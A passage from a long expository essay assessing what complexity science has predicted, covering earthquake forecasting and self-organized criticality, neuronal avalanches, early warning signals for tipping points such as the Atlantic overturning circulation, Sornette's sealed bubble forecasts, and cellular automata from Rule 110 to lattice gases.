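The theory did supply a new argument that nobody could predict individual earthquakes. In *Earthquakes Cannot Be Predicted* (1997), Geller, Jackson and colleagues reported the consensus of a London meeting in November 1996. On this view, the Earth is in a self-organized critical state in which any small earthquake may cascade into a large one. Whether it does so depends on fine details of the rock throughout a large volume. Nobody can measure these details, so individual earthquakes are "probably inherently unpredictable". Their evidence for the critical state was that earthquake sizes follow the same law at all but the largest scales.

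Geller and colleagues also made an empirical argument that doesn't depend on the theory. Researchers had reported thousands of supposed precursors, from changes in well water to odd animal behaviour, nearly always after the earthquake. When a group of prediction researchers set criteria for a valid precursor and asked for nominations, they received 31, and none met all the criteria. The most famous success was also doubtful. Chinese seismologists said they had predicted the magnitude 7.3 Haicheng earthquake of 1975 and that very few people had died. But an official publication in 1988 gave 1,328 deaths, and a swarm of small shocks in the day before the earthquake may have sent people outdoors without any forecast. Nobody predicted the Tangshan earthquake of 1976, which killed at least 240,000 people.

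The argument from theory is weaker than the one from failed precursors, because criticality alone does not make a system unpredictable. Anyone who can see all nine squares of the sandpile above can work out exactly how far the next avalanche will spread. Earthquakes are hard to predict because we can't see the equivalent details inside the Earth, and better instruments could in principle reduce that difficulty. Geller and colleagues partly conceded this when they wrote that it made no practical difference whether prediction was impossible or just "fiendishly difficult".

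Other objections concern the conclusion's scope. The seismologist Max Wyss replied in 1997 that earthquakes could have some measurable predictability even if nobody could name the day of the next one, as Zhuang and Sornette (2026) recount in *How to quantify earthquake predictability?*. They also describe the "dragon-king" hypothesis, which Sornette has championed, that some great earthquakes are outliers that grow by a distinct mechanism and so might give warning. Studies of the Haicheng and Tangshan earthquakes offer suggestive evidence for it, but no test on future earthquakes has confirmed it.

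The 1997 claim has held up for almost thirty years, since no method has reliably predicted the time, place and size of large earthquakes. Zhuang and Sornette also report that nobody has found a reliable way to forecast the size of the next earthquake from past ones, which is consistent with the idea that large earthquakes begin just as small ones do. But this record should be compared with what seismologists would have said without the theory. Geller and colleagues themselves write that leading authorities in nearly every era, except for a few years in the 1970s, thought prediction unfeasible, so the theory gave a new reason for an old view.

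### Eleven years of next-day forecasts

Earthquakes do cluster, and this makes a weaker kind of forecast possible. The most widely used model is the epidemic-type aftershock sequence, or ETAS, in which every earthquake can trigger others, and they can trigger more. The expected rate of earthquakes at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ κ(mᵢ) g(t − tᵢ)

Here μ is a steady background rate, and the sum runs over all past earthquakes. The factor κ grows exponentially with an earthquake's magnitude mᵢ, and g falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time since it struck. If each earthquake directly triggers ρ others on average, the long-run rate is μ/(1 − ρ). With ρ at 0.8, that is five times the background rate, so four in five earthquakes are aftershocks of earlier ones.

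The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international group of seismologists, has tested such models with unusual care. *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. Modellers from five countries submitted their code, and a testing centre in California ran it each day at midnight without the modellers' involvement. The models could use data only from earthquakes that had already happened, and their parameters stayed fixed for the whole period.

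Bayona, Serafini and colleagues published the most complete results in August 2026, in *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California*. They compared 21 models with the 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more that struck California between August 2007 and August 2018. Twenty of the models passed a test of the total number of earthquakes that allows for clustering. That test has wide limits, and only two models passed a stricter version that treats earthquakes as independent. Some forecasts were still close. A version of a related model called STEP forecast 254 earthquakes over about eight years, and 246 occurred. Fifteen of the 21 models also matched the earthquakes' locations.

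A comparison with a baseline, a fixed map of where earthquakes usually occur, is more informative. Bayona and colleagues scored each model by how much more probability it gave to the observed pattern than the map did, per map cell that had an earthquake. The score is a natural logarithm, so a gain of 1 means about 2.7 times as much probability and a gain of 5.85 means about 350 times as much.

| Period | Earthquakes | Best model | Gain over the fixed map |
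|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2007 – Jan 2009 | 69 | STEP | 1.25 |
| Jan 2009 – Sep 2010 | 214 | STEP and a version of ETAS | 5.85 |
| Sep 2010 – Jul 2012 | 72 (smaller region) | Updated STEP | 2.12 |
| Jul – Oct 2012 | 27 | STEP | 0.81 (not significant) |
| Jan 2013 – Jul 2016 | 131 | ETAS combined with a smoothing model | 4.16 |
| Oct 2016 – Aug 2018 | 38 | Version of ETAS with a varying background | 1.91 |

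The gains were largest in periods with big aftershock sequences, such as the one after the magnitude 7.2 El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake of April 2010. On the day of that earthquake, and on the first day of three other major sequences, every model forecast too few earthquakes. The models are good at forecasting what follows a large earthquake, but they don't predict the large earthquake itself. They can also be wrong about what follows, as with the magnitude 6.0 South Napa earthquake of 2014, which had no aftershocks of magnitude 3.95 or more.

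*Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models* tested a different group of California forecasts on earthquakes from 2011 to 2020. Some had beaten the same fixed map in hindsight, but none was significantly better on the new earthquakes. A newer model, UCERF3-ETAS, adds what geologists know about individual faults. Serafini, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of 10 Years of UCERF3-ETAS Next-day Forecasts*, found that it beat the 2007–2018 models in most periods. They tested it retrospectively, so the result is promising but not yet comparable with results from prospective tests.

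These forecasts are among the best-tested in any science of complex systems, and almost nothing in them comes from self-organized criticality. Most of the models that Serafini and colleagues list combine a background map with the Gutenberg–Richter law and a law for the decay of aftershocks that the seismologist Fusakichi Omori published in 1894. A few estimate some of these patterns directly from the data. None contains a mechanism by which the crust tunes itself to a critical point. In ETAS the long-run rate is finite only if ρ is below 1, which means that the modelled crust stays short of its critical point. The model also draws each earthquake's size at random from the Gutenberg–Richter law, regardless of earlier earthquakes. Self-organized criticality may explain why that law holds, but the forecasters could use the law without an explanation, so by the rule set out at the start, the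 credit for these forecasts belongs to seismology.

### The critical brain

Neuroscientists also adopted the sandpile model. Activity in the cortex often comes in bursts that spread from neuron to neuron. According to *The role of high-amplitude bursts of high-gamma activity*, researchers called these bursts neuronal avalanches because their statistics resembled those of sandpiles and forest fires. Let σ be the average number of further spikes that one spike sets off, the counterpart of ρ for earthquakes. An avalanche that begins with one spike has an average size of 1/(1 − σ), which is 10 spikes when σ is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and infinite when it is 1. Above 1, activity can grow without limit, as in an epileptic seizure.

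The critical-brain hypothesis is that a healthy brain keeps itself near σ = 1. *Synergy mediates long-range correlations in the visual cortex near criticality* (2026) lists the supposed advantages, including sensitivity to the widest range of stimuli and communication between distant regions. The best evidence is that avalanches with power-law sizes appear in very different preparations. According to *Maximum entropy models of neuronal populations at and off criticality* (2025), researchers first saw them in slices of rat cortex and have since reported them in living rats, monkeys and people. Simple branching theory predicts that at σ = 1 the number of avalanches of size s falls as s^(−1.5), and *Large-scale neuromorphic modeling of cortical networks on FPGA* (2026) describes an exponent of about 1.5 as a consistent finding. This match to a predicted exponent is stronger evidence than a straight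 line on a logarithmic plot alone.

The evidence that the cortex operates near a critical point is still inconclusive. *Symmetry breaking and avalanche shapes in modular neural networks* (2026) notes that mechanisms with no critical point can also produce power laws in the sizes and durations of avalanches. Some recordings have also put the cortex below the critical point. Stefens, Rajpal and colleagues (2026), in *Arousal-informed neuronal avalanches operate near criticality*, attribute this to narrow fields of view, which miss parts of overlapping avalanches. They recorded thousands of neurons across the visual cortex of awake mice and separated the overlapping avalanches. They found several overlapping subnetworks at different distances from criticality, and the avalanches linked to arousal came closest.

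That result supports a modest version of the hypothesis and counts against the original idea that the whole brain sits at a single critical point. Evidence from disease is no more settled. *Investigating structural and functional aspects of the brain's criticality in stroke* (2023) cites work using a simple simulation based on stroke patients' brain wiring, in which more severe strokes went with a greater loss of critical behaviour, but it adds that a badly injured brain might equally well remain critical. If the hypothesis is compatible with both outcomes, observing either one does not test it. A useful version would have to specify in advance which networks should be near the critical point, how near, and what should happen when injury or anaesthesia moves them away.

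### From a power law back to its cause

Bak and colleagues argued that a system at a critical point should show power laws. Many of their readers inferred the converse, that a system showing a power law is at a critical point. This is a logical mistake, because power laws easily arise without criticality. The more often they do, the less a power law supports criticality.

If firms double in size every year and half of the remaining firms close at random each year, half reach twice their starting size, a quarter reach four times and an eighth reach eight times. The chance that a firm reaches x times its starting size before it closes is 1/x, a power law, although the firms don't interact and nothing is near a critical point. Reed and Hughes worked out the general form of this mechanism, which the statistician Cosma Shalizi mentions in his notebook page *Self-Organized Criticality*. Shalizi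 calls Bak's theory "one of many, many ways of generating power law distributions".

Marković and Gros describe another route to power laws, which Jean Carlson proposed with John Doyle, who later led the study of the internet's routers. An engineer or natural selection may tune a system to withstand common shocks with as few resources as possible. The damage from rare shocks it was not built for can then follow a power law. Large failures in such a system come from its design, but a planner who mistook it for a sandpile would regard them as unavoidable.

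Watkins and colleagues, several of whom have spent much of their careers on the theory, accept the logical point but deny that it refutes Bak. They distinguish the claim that some systems tune themselves to a phase transition from two broader claims, that self-organized criticality causes all fractals (shapes that look alike at many scales) and that it causes all power laws. They say researchers have long known that both broader claims are wrong, and that, as far as they know, Bak never made the one about power laws. They think his real subject was correlation across space and time, and that he used event sizes only as a proxy for it.

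This reply defends only a narrower theory. Critics had some basis for attributing a universal claim to the 1987 paper, which offered one mechanism for resistors, rivers, stars and coastlines, although it never mentioned all power laws. The narrower claim is that self-tuned critical systems can exist, which doesn't establish whether a given fault, brain or market is one of them. Writing after 25 years of research, Watkins and colleagues found that computer simulations confirmed this claim, but that even it had "no unambiguous, unquestioned evidence" from nature. They thought experiments were getting closer.

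Watkins and colleagues make a better case for the theory as a guide to research. Solar flares, the aurora and the hot plasma in fusion reactors all release energy in bursts of many sizes, and the sandpile model gave physicists a reason to study these bursts together and measure their size distributions. They also propose a stricter test than a size distribution. Researchers would measure how strongly activity at one place and time is correlated with activity at others, and check whether the correlation falls off as a power law in both distance and time. The sizes of lunar craters or the lengths of hospital queues can't meet this test on their own, even if they form a straight line on a logarithmic plot.

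## Can warning signs reveal a coming tipping point?

Self-organized criticality gave seismologists a reason to expect no warning of a large earthquake. Other complexity researchers have argued nearly the opposite about tipping points, the thresholds past which a lake, a forest or an ocean current shifts to a different state and doesn't easily return. They hold that many such systems show the same statistical changes before they tip, whatever they are made of. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, notes that scientists have considered these changes "universal" precursors. The mathematics of thresholds is older than complexity science, but the claim that it provides general warning signs came from the field itself.

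### Why recovery slows down

As some systems approach a tipping point, they take longer to recover from small disturbances, which researchers call critical slowing down. Such a system is like a ball in a bowl of syrup. When the sides are steep, a nudged ball soon returns to the bottom. As the bowl becomes shallower, the ball takes longer to return, and at the tipping point its resting place disappears. Researchers can look for this slowing without disturbing the system themselves, because weather and other small events disturb it all the time.

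The simplest description is the first-order autoregressive model,

xₜ₊₁ = ρxₜ + εₜ

where x is the system's distance from its normal state, ε is a fresh random knock with variance σ², and ρ is the share of the old deviation that survives until the next measurement. It is also the correlation between successive measurements. Five steps after a knock, 3% of the deviation remains if ρ is 0.5, but 59% remains if ρ is 0.9. Over a long run the variance V is the same at every step, so V = ρ²V + σ², which gives

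V = σ² / (1 − ρ²)

With ρ at 0.5 the variance is 1.33 times that of the knocks, and with ρ at 0.9 it is 5.26 times. As a system loses stability, each measurement should therefore resemble the previous one more closely, while the measurements as a whole vary more. Variance alone is ambiguous, because rougher weather also raises it.

### An experiment on a whole lake

Most early evidence came from past collapses, but Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, set out to cause one. They gradually added largemouth bass to a lake full of the small plankton-eating fish that bass eat. A model and earlier experiments had led them to expect that the bass would take over the food web, and that warning signals would appear along the way. As a control, they used a nearby lake that had the same weather and was already dominated by bass, and they left it undisturbed.

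The lake had 39 adult bass at the start. The researchers added 12 in July 2008 and another 30 in June and July 2009, and by late August 2009 the bass had produced nearly 1,300 young. Floating sensors measured chlorophyll, which indicates the amount of algae, every five minutes. By mid-August 2010 the two lakes had similar chlorophyll and similar numbers of small fish.

The first signal came in late 2008, when slow fluctuations in chlorophyll began to outweigh fast ones. Variance was high for most of 2009 and early 2010. In July 2009, and again until late July 2010, the recovery rate was close to zero and successive daily measurements were almost perfectly correlated. The clearest signals came about 13 months before the change was complete. The control lake showed no comparable pattern.

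This was a successful prediction, and the control lake makes the weather an unlikely explanation. But the small fish were already declining when the signals appeared, so the signals detected a change in progress. The experiment did not test whether anyone could still have reversed it, or whether the signals gave more notice than counting the fish would have. Carpenter and colleagues called their conditions "ideal" because the change was slow and the measurements were frequent. One manipulated lake and one control can't establish how often such a warning system would raise a false alarm, although the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse* describes the system as "validated".

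### Collapses without warning, and warnings without collapse

Critical slowing down occurs only if a system's current state becomes less stable. A storm or a run of bad luck can push a system out of a state that is as stable as ever, with no slowing to detect. Rapid change can also delay the signal. In simulations by Lohmann, a system driven quickly past its threshold showed a strong signal only long afterwards, when it was about to collapse. The same signals can also appear before mild, reversible changes.

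Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, found a flaw in how researchers had tested the signals. Many studies searched records of known collapses for rising variance or correlation just before the collapse. To see how this affects the evidence, Boettiger and Hastings simulated an animal population that dies out if it falls below a certain size. They held all conditions constant, so the population never approached a tipping point, but it collapsed by chance in 266 runs.

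They then measured the trends in variance and correlation before each collapse. Many of these runs showed a much stronger upward trend than runs of the same model in general. A population that reaches the fatal size by chance usually gets there through a quick series of losses. Successive counts during these losses are close to each other and far from the average, which raises both correlation and variance.

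Boettiger and Hastings argue that these forecasts should not count as successes, even though the populations did collapse. They say a collapse was still unlikely when the forecast was made, because the population still tended to return to its normal size.

Most such slides end in recovery, and a study that selects only collapses leaves them out. Boettiger and Hastings's follow-up, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), adds that any unusually large deviation can mislead in this way, whether or not a collapse follows. A stricter method, which fitted a model of an approaching threshold, raised no false alarm in any of the 266 runs, though they warn that it isn't immune to the bias. Experiments with many replicates avoid the bias because researchers see every outcome.

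### A date for the Atlantic

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm surface water north and returns cold water south at depth. Its collapse would severely affect the climate around the North Atlantic. In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) used critical slowing down to estimate when the circulation might collapse.

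Continuous monitoring of the circulation began only in 2004, so they used sea-surface temperatures south of Greenland from 1870 to 2020 as a substitute. The variance and correlation of these temperatures had both risen above their natural range. To estimate when the circulation would reach its threshold, they assumed that it has been approaching at a steady pace. In their model, the square of the recovery rate then falls in a straight line to zero at the threshold. The best-fitting line started in 1924 and reached zero in 2057. By this estimate, the recovery rate itself fell by a little under half in the 96 years to 2020 and would lose the rest in the next 37.

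A second method, which fitted the whole model at once, gave 2065, with a 95% range of 2037 to 2109. Some accounts quote a range of 2034 to 2128, from Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's preprint. The estimated date depends heavily on how the temperatures are corrected for global warming. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen subtracted twice the global average warming because this region warms faster than the world as a whole. They also tried two alternatives.

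| Multiple of global warming subtracted | Estimated year of tipping | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2123 | 2075–2288 |
| 2 (preferred) | 2065 | 2037–2109 |
| 3 | 2068 | 2037–2101 |

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen preferred 2 because it best matched another estimate of the circulation's strength. Still, one choice about the data can move the estimated date by 58 years, more than the distance from 2065 to either end of the preferred range. They also acknowledge that each range covers only the random error that would remain if the model were right. Lohmann objects that such fits hide the large uncertainty in assuming a particular model and pace.

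His objection to the temperature record is more basic. In several climate models, the strength of the circulation itself shows no warning signal before a collapse, so even a record that tracked that strength perfectly might give no warning. Researchers who searched simulated collapses for regions of rising variability found about as many regions where it fell. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra simulated a collapse in a detailed climate model and found that the statistical signals depended on which stretch of time they analysed (*Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, 2024).

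Van Westen and colleagues nevertheless think that the circulation is heading for a tipping point, based on the amount of fresh water it carries across the Atlantic's southern boundary. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) supports this view, reporting declining stability in the eastern part of the northern Atlantic in both observations and climate models. The models match the observations only if they warm by more than the Paris Agreement's goal, which suggests that they make the circulation too stable. By contrast, *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* points to newly identified mechanisms that should stabilize the circulation. It adds that no model in the main set behind the latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) showed an abrupt collapse this century, although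 the IPCC has lowered its confidence in that finding.

In June 2026, 61 experts met to discuss the evidence. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports broad agreement that the circulation will weaken as the world warms, and that statistical warning signals are "not yet fit for purpose in real-world application", partly because of false alarms. The experts disagreed about whether the circulation could tip under realistic warming and whether North Atlantic surface temperatures reliably track it.

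Lohmann describes a "catch-22" behind the dispute. A universal signal was appealing because it would work without a realistic model of the system, but without such a model nobody can tell whether a total collapse or a minor rearrangement is coming. He would accept the signals as one line of evidence if theory, physical understanding, simulations and observations all agreed.

More specific precursors may be easier to test. *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* (van Westen and Dijkstra, 2026) describes an ocean simulation in which the Gulf Stream jumped 219 km north within two years, a few decades before the circulation collapsed. Satellites show a northward trend at the same place since 1993, but a trend is weaker evidence than a jump. For now, the collapse date forecast in 2023 deserves little weight because critics have shown that the method is unreliable, but this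 isn't evidence that the circulation is safe.

### Sealed forecasts of financial crashes

Didier Sornette, who championed the "dragon-king" hypothesis about earthquakes, has led a more testable effort in finance. His group at ETH Zurich holds that traders who imitate one another can drive a price up faster than exponentially, with swings that quicken as a critical time approaches. They fit the price P at time t with

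ln P = A + B|t − t_c|^α + C|t − t_c|^α cos(ω ln|t − t_c| + φ)

where t_c is the most likely end of the bubble. Each swing is shorter than the last by a constant factor. If that factor is two, successive peaks of the cosine might come eight, four, two and one months before t_c. The formula has seven adjustable parameters, so a close fit to past prices proves little.

*Bubble Diagnosis and Prediction of the 2005-2007 and 2008-2009 Chinese stock market* (2009) lists the group's successes, including the 2006 peak in American house prices, and reports that some other forecasts fared worse. To rule out selective reporting, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2009) began *The Financial Bubble Experiment*. They withheld each forecast but published a digital fingerprint of it, which would no longer match if anyone altered the text, and promised to reveal every forecast about six months later.

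The first round had four forecasts, and the group counted gold and the Brazilian share index as successes. Gold fell by 13%, but its 90% window was almost 11 months long. The Brazilian index stopped climbing inside its window, but the 11% fall came about two weeks after the window closed. A bond index had slowed before the group published its forecast, and cotton fell by 12% but then recovered. The group had not defined success in advance, and admitted that it would have been better to do so.

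In the second volume of *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2010) predicted when four more bubbles would end. In the third, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010) did the same for 25 assets. They later gave 15 of these predictions the best score, five a neutral score and three the worst, and left two blank. They called the scoring "somewhat subjective". At least 20 of the 25 assets had a major correction within three days of the last price the group used, so many of the apparent hits reflect a single movement across world markets. The group sealed its predictions in exemplary fashion, but the scores can't show whether the method beat chance, because the group had no scoring rule and didn't report how often randomly placed windows of the same length would have done as well.

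### What a fair test needs

A warning has to come early enough for people to act on it. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) found signals up to 250 years before a collapse in a climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. The temperature record behind the 2023 forecast covers 150 years. A fair test measures lead time from when a signal crosses a limit that the researchers set beforehand, because anyone who already knows the date of a collapse can usually find an earlier fluctuation that looks like a warning.

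The false-alarm rate matters just as much. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 lakes are approaching a tipping point and a signal flags nine of them. If it also flags one in ten of the stable lakes, it raises 99 false alarms, and only one alarm in 12 is real. Researchers can't estimate the false-alarm rate from collapses alone. They also need data from systems that did not collapse, chosen before anyone knew the outcome and monitored in the same way. The same applies to proposed precursors of new skills in neural networks.

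Researchers can collect such cases from laboratory populations and small lakes, but they have only one Atlantic to observe. Lohmann suggests looking for smaller, recent shifts in ocean currents to check the signals against. Researchers can also simulate as many stable and collapsing oceans as they need to estimate the false-alarm rate, but the estimate is only as reliable as the simulation.

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how much a response costs and how much damage a missed collapse would do. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen argue that the stakes in the Atlantic are too high to ignore their indicators. That is a good reason to fund more monitoring, which costs little compared with the damage from a collapse, but a weaker reason to plan for a collapse around mid-century. An expensive plan tied to a date needs some evidence that the method can predict dates accurately.

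## What have cellular automata predicted?

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states. All the cells update at once by the same rule, which depends only on nearby cells. Bak's sandpile is one example. Researchers know the exact rules of these systems because they write them, whereas people who forecast oceans and markets never know the exact rules of theirs. John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam introduced cellular automata in the 1940s to study self-reproduction, and the physicist Stephen Wolfram made the simplest ones famous in the 1980s. He argued that a system can be impossible to predict even when its rules are simple and fully known.

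### One rule, run by hand

Wolfram's "elementary" automata are rows of cells. Each cell is 0 or 1, and its next value depends on its own current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. A rule's number is its eight outputs, listed from pattern 111 down to 000 and read as a binary number. Rule 110, for example, has the outputs 01101110.

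Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, puts the same rule in words. A 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1, and every other cell stays as it is. Starting from a single 1, the row develops like this:

```
start    0 0 0 0 0 1 0
step 1   0 0 0 0 1 1 0
step 2   0 0 0 1 1 1 0
step 3   0 0 1 1 0 1 0
step 4   0 1 1 1 1 1 0
step 5   1 1 0 0 0 1 0
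```

In longer runs, small structures travel across a regular background and collide. Wolfram sorted automata into four classes by their typical long-run behaviour.

| Class | Typical behaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Settles into one uniform state | Rule 128 |
| 2 | Settles into fixed, repeating or nested patterns | Rule 154 |
| 3 | Looks random | Rule 30 |
| 4 | Produces local structures that move and interact | Rule 110 |

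Wolfram speculated that every class 4 rule can carry out any computation, given the right starting row. Matthew Cook later proved this for Rule 110. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes the two steps of the proof. Cook first showed that a simple device called a cyclic tag system can imitate any Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. A cyclic tag system repeatedly deletes the first symbol of a string and, if that symbol was a 1, adds the next item from a fixed list to the end. Cook then arranged Rule 110's moving structures so that their collisions carry out these operations.

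The proof confirmed Wolfram's guess for one rule. Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield had already pointed out in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos* (1993) that nobody could verify the general version of the guess, because class 4 has no exact definition.

### Systems without a shortcut

Some automata are easy to predict. Under Rule 128, a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1 a step earlier. A block of w ones therefore loses a cell at each end each step and has w − 2t cells after t steps, so we can calculate when it will vanish without running the rule. Wolfram called a system computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut, so that finding its state after a million steps requires running all million steps or doing an equally long calculation. He conjectured that most class 3 and class 4 rules are irreducible, and that irreducibility in natural systems is the underlying reason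 scientists struggle with complex systems.

Rule 110 is the best support for the idea. Since it can simulate any computer, a general shortcut for Rule 110 would be a shortcut for every computation. Cook's original construction left a loophole, because it seemed to need exponentially many steps. If Rule 110 took a billion steps to simulate thirty steps of a computer, running the computer would be a shortcut. Cook credits Turlough Neary and Damien Woods with showing that the number of steps grows only polynomially, which closes most of the loophole. The proof covers only specially prepared starting rows, so it doesn't show that a typical row is hard to predict.

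The evidence for other rules is weaker. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram offered money for answers to three questions about the centre column that Rule 30 produces from a single 1. One is whether the column ever starts to repeat, which it doesn't do in the first billion steps. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, proved in September that the column never becomes constant, but left open whether it eventually repeats with a longer period. Another prize question, about how much computation it takes to find a distant cell, is the most closely related to irreducibility. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135*, from the same month, does not answer it. Irreducibility was therefore still a conjecture even for Wolfram's leading example.

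### What large-scale descriptions can predict

Forecasters rarely need every detail of a system. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004) asked whether an automaton that is hard to predict cell by cell might have a simpler large-scale description, as a fluid does. Having such a description is emergence in the coarse-graining sense, and they could test for it exactly in automata.

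They divided the row into blocks of N cells and chose a table P that turns each block into a single coarse cell. Let A be the original rule and B a candidate rule for the coarse cells. The description works if, for every possible starting row,

P(N steps of A) = one step of B on P(starting row)

Running the full system and then blurring the result must give exactly the same answer as blurring first and then running the simpler system. If blurring replaces each block of four binary cells with one of two coarse states, there are 65,534 ways to assign the states, excluding the two that give every block the same state.

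Rule 146, a class 3 rule, shows how this can succeed. It gives 1 for the patterns 001, 100 and 111, and 0 for the rest. Three neighbouring ones can arise only from five neighbouring ones a step earlier, and from nine three steps earlier. If P marks a block of three cells as 1 only when all three are 1, then a block is marked 1 after three steps only if it and both neighbouring blocks were marked 1 at the start. The blocks therefore follow Rule 128, which is easy to predict.

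Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 elementary rules, including members of all four classes. They found none for Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 or the mirror-image and colour-swapped versions of each, 16 rules in all. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) used a faster algorithm to search every pair of elementary rules with blocks of up to seven cells. They found 56 new coarse-grainings but none for these 16 rules, and could not say whether any exist. Rule 30 is therefore still a plausible example of a system that resists this kind of simplification.

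The figure of 240 overstates how much anyone can usefully predict. Rule 110 is the only elementary rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be irreducible. Its simplest coarse description relies on the fact that the pattern 01010 can never appear after the start, and it predicts only that this pattern will stay absent, which they call trivial. Their more detailed descriptions of Rule 110 remove redundant information but leave the hard part. Rule 146, which nobody had proved irreducible, has a more interesting description, but it predicts only how solid blocks shrink, not the random-looking pattern around them.

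A longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), gives a better example. It takes a 14-state automaton that can imitate all others, fills in the unused entries of its rule table, and finds a four-state description that correctly tracks three kinds of lasting structure. This shows that an irreducible system can be predictable at some scales. But the quantity a forecaster cares about, such as a price or a death toll, may not be one of the predictable ones. Wolfram had also accepted that irreducible systems contain pockets of reducibility, so the disagreement is mostly about how large and useful those pockets are.

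### Evolution at the edge of chaos

Another claim about automata, the "edge of chaos", became one of complexity science's best-known ideas. Christopher Langton, a pioneer of artificial life, described each two-state rule by a number λ, the fraction of entries in its rule table that give 1. When λ is near 0, rows quickly freeze. As λ rises, the average behaviour becomes periodic, then complicated and finally chaotic. Langton compared this change to a phase transition and proposed that automata capable of complex computation are most likely to lie near it, at the edge of chaos. He reasoned that computation needs both memory, which very chaotic systems lose, and communication, which frozen systems lack.

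In 1988 Norman Packard reported experimental support. He used a genetic algorithm, which scores a population of rules, discards the worst and replaces them with mixed and mutated copies of the rest. The rules had to turn every cell in a row to 1 if the row began with more ones than zeros, and to 0 if it began with more zeros. This is hard because each cell's next value depends on only seven cells, itself and three on either side, so information has to cross the row in small steps. Packard had placed the critical regions at λ of about 0.25 and 0.80. After 100 generations his rules clustered at about 0.24 and 0.83, and he concluded that evolution favours the edge of chaos when a task requires complex computation.

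Mitchell and colleagues tried to reproduce the result. They could not obtain all of Packard's settings, so they chose reasonable values and checked that small changes made no difference. In each of their 30 runs, they tested 100 rules per generation on 300 random rows of 149 cells. A rule's score was the fraction of cells with the right value after about 320 steps.

The rules in Mitchell, Crutchfield and Hraber's experiment clustered at about 0.43 and 0.57, far from the critical regions. *Dynamics, Computation, and the "Edge of Chaos"* reports that about 66% of Packard's final rules lay in the bins around the critical values, compared with only five of the 3,000 rules in the new experiment.

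This is because the task stays the same if we swap ones and zeros, so a good rule shouldn't favour either. A rule with λ well below one half turns most patterns into 0. If a row has a slim majority of ones, the rule may remove enough of them to leave a majority of zeros, and then settle on the wrong answer. A rule that other researchers had designed by hand, with a λ of exactly one half, scored about 0.98, while the best evolved rules reached 0.95. Mutation and mixing also push λ towards one half, because most rule tables have roughly equal numbers of ones and zeros. When Mitchell and colleagues turned selection off, the population still drifted close to one half within about ten generations.

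The two peaks came from two versions of a crude strategy. Some rules turned the row to zeros unless it contained a large block of ones, which they then expanded. Others did the reverse. A λ slightly below or above one half, respectively, kept these rules from wrongly creating such a block.

Mitchell and colleagues suspected that Packard's clusters came from features of his algorithm, such as regularly adding new random rules and using a higher mutation rate, but could not confirm this. Packard's was the only published experiment that directly linked λ to computing ability, so its failure left the hypothesis with little support. The strong version of the hypothesis, that any automaton performing a complex computation must be near a critical λ, is false. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that a looser version might be true, but said that nobody had formulated one precisely enough to test.

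The idea spread to other systems anyway. Engineers who build reservoir computers, which feed a signal into a fixed network and train only the readout, often repeated that these computers work best at the edge of chaos. Carroll (2020), in *Do Reservoir Computers Work Best at the Edge of Chaos?*, found that this may hold in some cases but not in general. *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026) accepts this finding and adds that the network's entropy peaks near the edge even when its prediction accuracy does not.

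### Fluids from a grid of particles

Cellular automata did better with fluids. In a lattice gas, particles hop between points on a grid and collide by rules that preserve their number and total momentum. Physicists hoped averages over many particles would obey the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe real fluids.

Boghosian's *Lattice Gases and Cellular Automata* describes an early attempt to simulate a fluid, made in the 1970s by Hardy, de Pazzis and Pomeau. They used a square grid, on which two particles that met head-on left at right angles to their original paths. Sound travelled at the same speed in every direction, but *Simulating Three-Dimensional Hydrodynamics on a Cellular-Automata Machine* explains that the flow depended on its direction relative to the grid. In 1986 Frisch, Hasslacher and Pomeau solved this problem with a triangular grid, which gives each particle six possible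 directions instead of four.

We can show why two more directions are enough by choosing a line, raising each unit velocity's component along that line to a power, and adding up the results.

| Grid | Line | Sum of squares | Sum of fourth powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Along a grid direction | 2 | 2 |
| Square | Halfway between two directions | 2 | 1 |
| Triangular | Along a grid direction | 3 | 2.25 |
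| Triangular | Halfway between two directions | 3 | 2.25 |

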